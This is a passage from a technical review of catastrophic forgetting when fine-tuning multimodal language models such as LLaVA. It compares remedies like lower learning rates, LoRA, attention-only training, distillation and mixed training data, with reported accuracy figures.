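The next table gives final accuracy on the ImageNet questions and the change from before tuning on the two kinds of test with new images. (The paper's own heading assigns the fourth column to new questions about familiar images. The numbers match its results for familiar questions about new images, so the heading appears to be a slip.)

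| Part trained | Learning rate | ImageNet questions | New images, familiar question | New images, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, all weights | 0.00001 | 91.6% | −16.6 | −33.6 |
| Language model, all weights | 0.000001 | 91.4% | +1.1 | −1.5 |
| Language model, LoRA | 0.0001 | 91.1% | +0.5 | −3.0 |
| Vision encoder | 0.00001 | 91.1% | −9.9 | −2.8 |
| Vision encoder | 0.000001 | 91.0% | −1.4 | +0.5 |
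| Adapter | 0.00001 | 89.7% | −0.6 | −0.3 |

Cutting the learning rate to a tenth removed nearly all of these losses and barely reduced target performance. The low rate also worked with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. LLaVA-1.5-7B improved from 65.5% to 91.4% on the ImageNet questions and from 66.4% to 70.1% on new images, but lost 3.7 points when both the images and the questions were new. On microscope images of blood cells, the 3B model's accuracy rose from 18.2% to 84.3%, while its score on the general tests fell by less than a point.

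At the higher learning rate, the damage depended on which part of the model was trained. Training the encoder mostly harmed recognition of flowers, cars and objects. Training the language model lowered performance on both kinds of test, and the drop was twice as large on the one with new questions.

The low rate did not protect performance on new questions about familiar images. Accuracy on ImageWikiQA fell from 53.4% to 43.0%. To find out why, Li and colleagues replaced one wrong option in each question with the name of the object in the picture, such as an animal's name in a question about where it lives. The original model's accuracy fell from 53.4% to 42.1%. The tuned model's fell from 43.0% to 5.6%, far below chance, because it was choosing the object's name regardless of the question.

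Mixing other tasks into the training data reduced the forgetting. When half the examples came from LLaVA-665K, a broad set of instructions and answers about images, ImageWikiQA accuracy improved markedly and ImageNet accuracy stayed within about a point. Adding flower classification helped little, while adding questions about text in pictures helped more. The variety of questions therefore seems to matter more than the variety of images.

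Li and colleagues conclude that people have overstated the danger of forgetting, but their test is easier than the earlier ones. Each question has only four lettered options, so favouring ImageNet names that are not among them does not lower the model's score. Having so few options also makes a loss of fine distinctions harder to see; for example, the gap between LLaVA and CLIP is narrow with two candidates. Asking the tuned model to name a flower or car from the full list would be closer to the CLIP benchmarks.

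### Which CLIP remedies carry over

Limiting the size of the update reduces forgetting in both kinds of model, and limiting which weights are updated can too. When Zhu and colleagues tuned the whole language model on five tasks in turn, the average score on held-out tasks fell by 23.3 points. When they trained only its attention matrices, the average fell by 0.6 points, and the model kept more than three quarters of the gain on new tasks. Niss and colleagues' A-CLIP had protected CLIP in a similar way. Zhu and colleagues suggest that attention mostly selects and combines information, while the feed-forward layers between attention steps push the output towards particular words.

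LoRA is less reliable as a safeguard. It did little harm in Li and colleagues' experiment, but when Zhai and colleagues used it to train LLaVA's language model, accuracy on other datasets collapsed. The two experiments used different models, answer formats and target datasets, so it is unclear why the results differed.

Distillation and weight interpolation also reduce forgetting in multimodal chat models. Zhu and colleagues found that WiSE-FT, a weight interpolation method, could preserve held-out accuracy better than distillation, but only if the mixing coefficient was chosen carefully for each task. Distillation reliably reduced forgetting but sometimes slowed learning.

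*LLaVAFlow* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses distillation to protect the link between images and words. The paper applies the language model's final word-scoring layer to its intermediate states. In the original LLaVA, the state for a patch of a cat picture came to represent the word "cat" as it passed through the layers. After tuning with an existing method, it no longer did. This corresponds to CLIP image embeddings drifting away from their class names, although the evidence consists of individual examples.

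Their method compares the states entering the language model, $h_0$, with those leaving it, $h_L$. After normalising both, it computes a table of relations between every pair of positions:

$$
F=\tilde h_L\tilde h_0^\top+\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{D}}
$$

Here $D$ is the length of each state, and $Q$ and $K$ are learned projections of $\tilde h_L$ and $\tilde h_0$. Training encourages the tuned model's tables to share as much information as possible with the original's. After LoRA training on image captions, average accuracy on four question-answering benchmarks fell from 61.1% to 53.8% without this method and to 57.5% with it. An older distillation method kept accuracy at 59.9%, but the model learned captioning slightly less well. Yuan and colleagues did not test classification or separate format errors from other errors, and a model trained to write captions may well answer short questions in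 the wrong format.

Varying the questions has no direct counterpart for CLIP, because CLIP doesn't take questions as input. The nearest equivalent is using outside image-caption pairs, and in both cases the benefit seems to come from variety.

Evidence is mixed on whether a low learning rate prevents forgetting when developers fine-tune a model repeatedly. Li and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on five fields in turn at a low rate. Its accuracy on the first, remote sensing, was 77.1% just after training on that field and 79.1% at the end. But in Colasurdo's *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (2026), a lower rate was not enough for Janus-Pro-7B, which both generates images and answers questions about them. Three LoRA runs in a row destroyed the skill learned one run earlier and badly damaged general text ability, even when the learning rate was cut to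 a fifth. Constraining the outputs that the current run was not training, whether text or images, prevented the damage to untrained abilities without reducing what the model learned.
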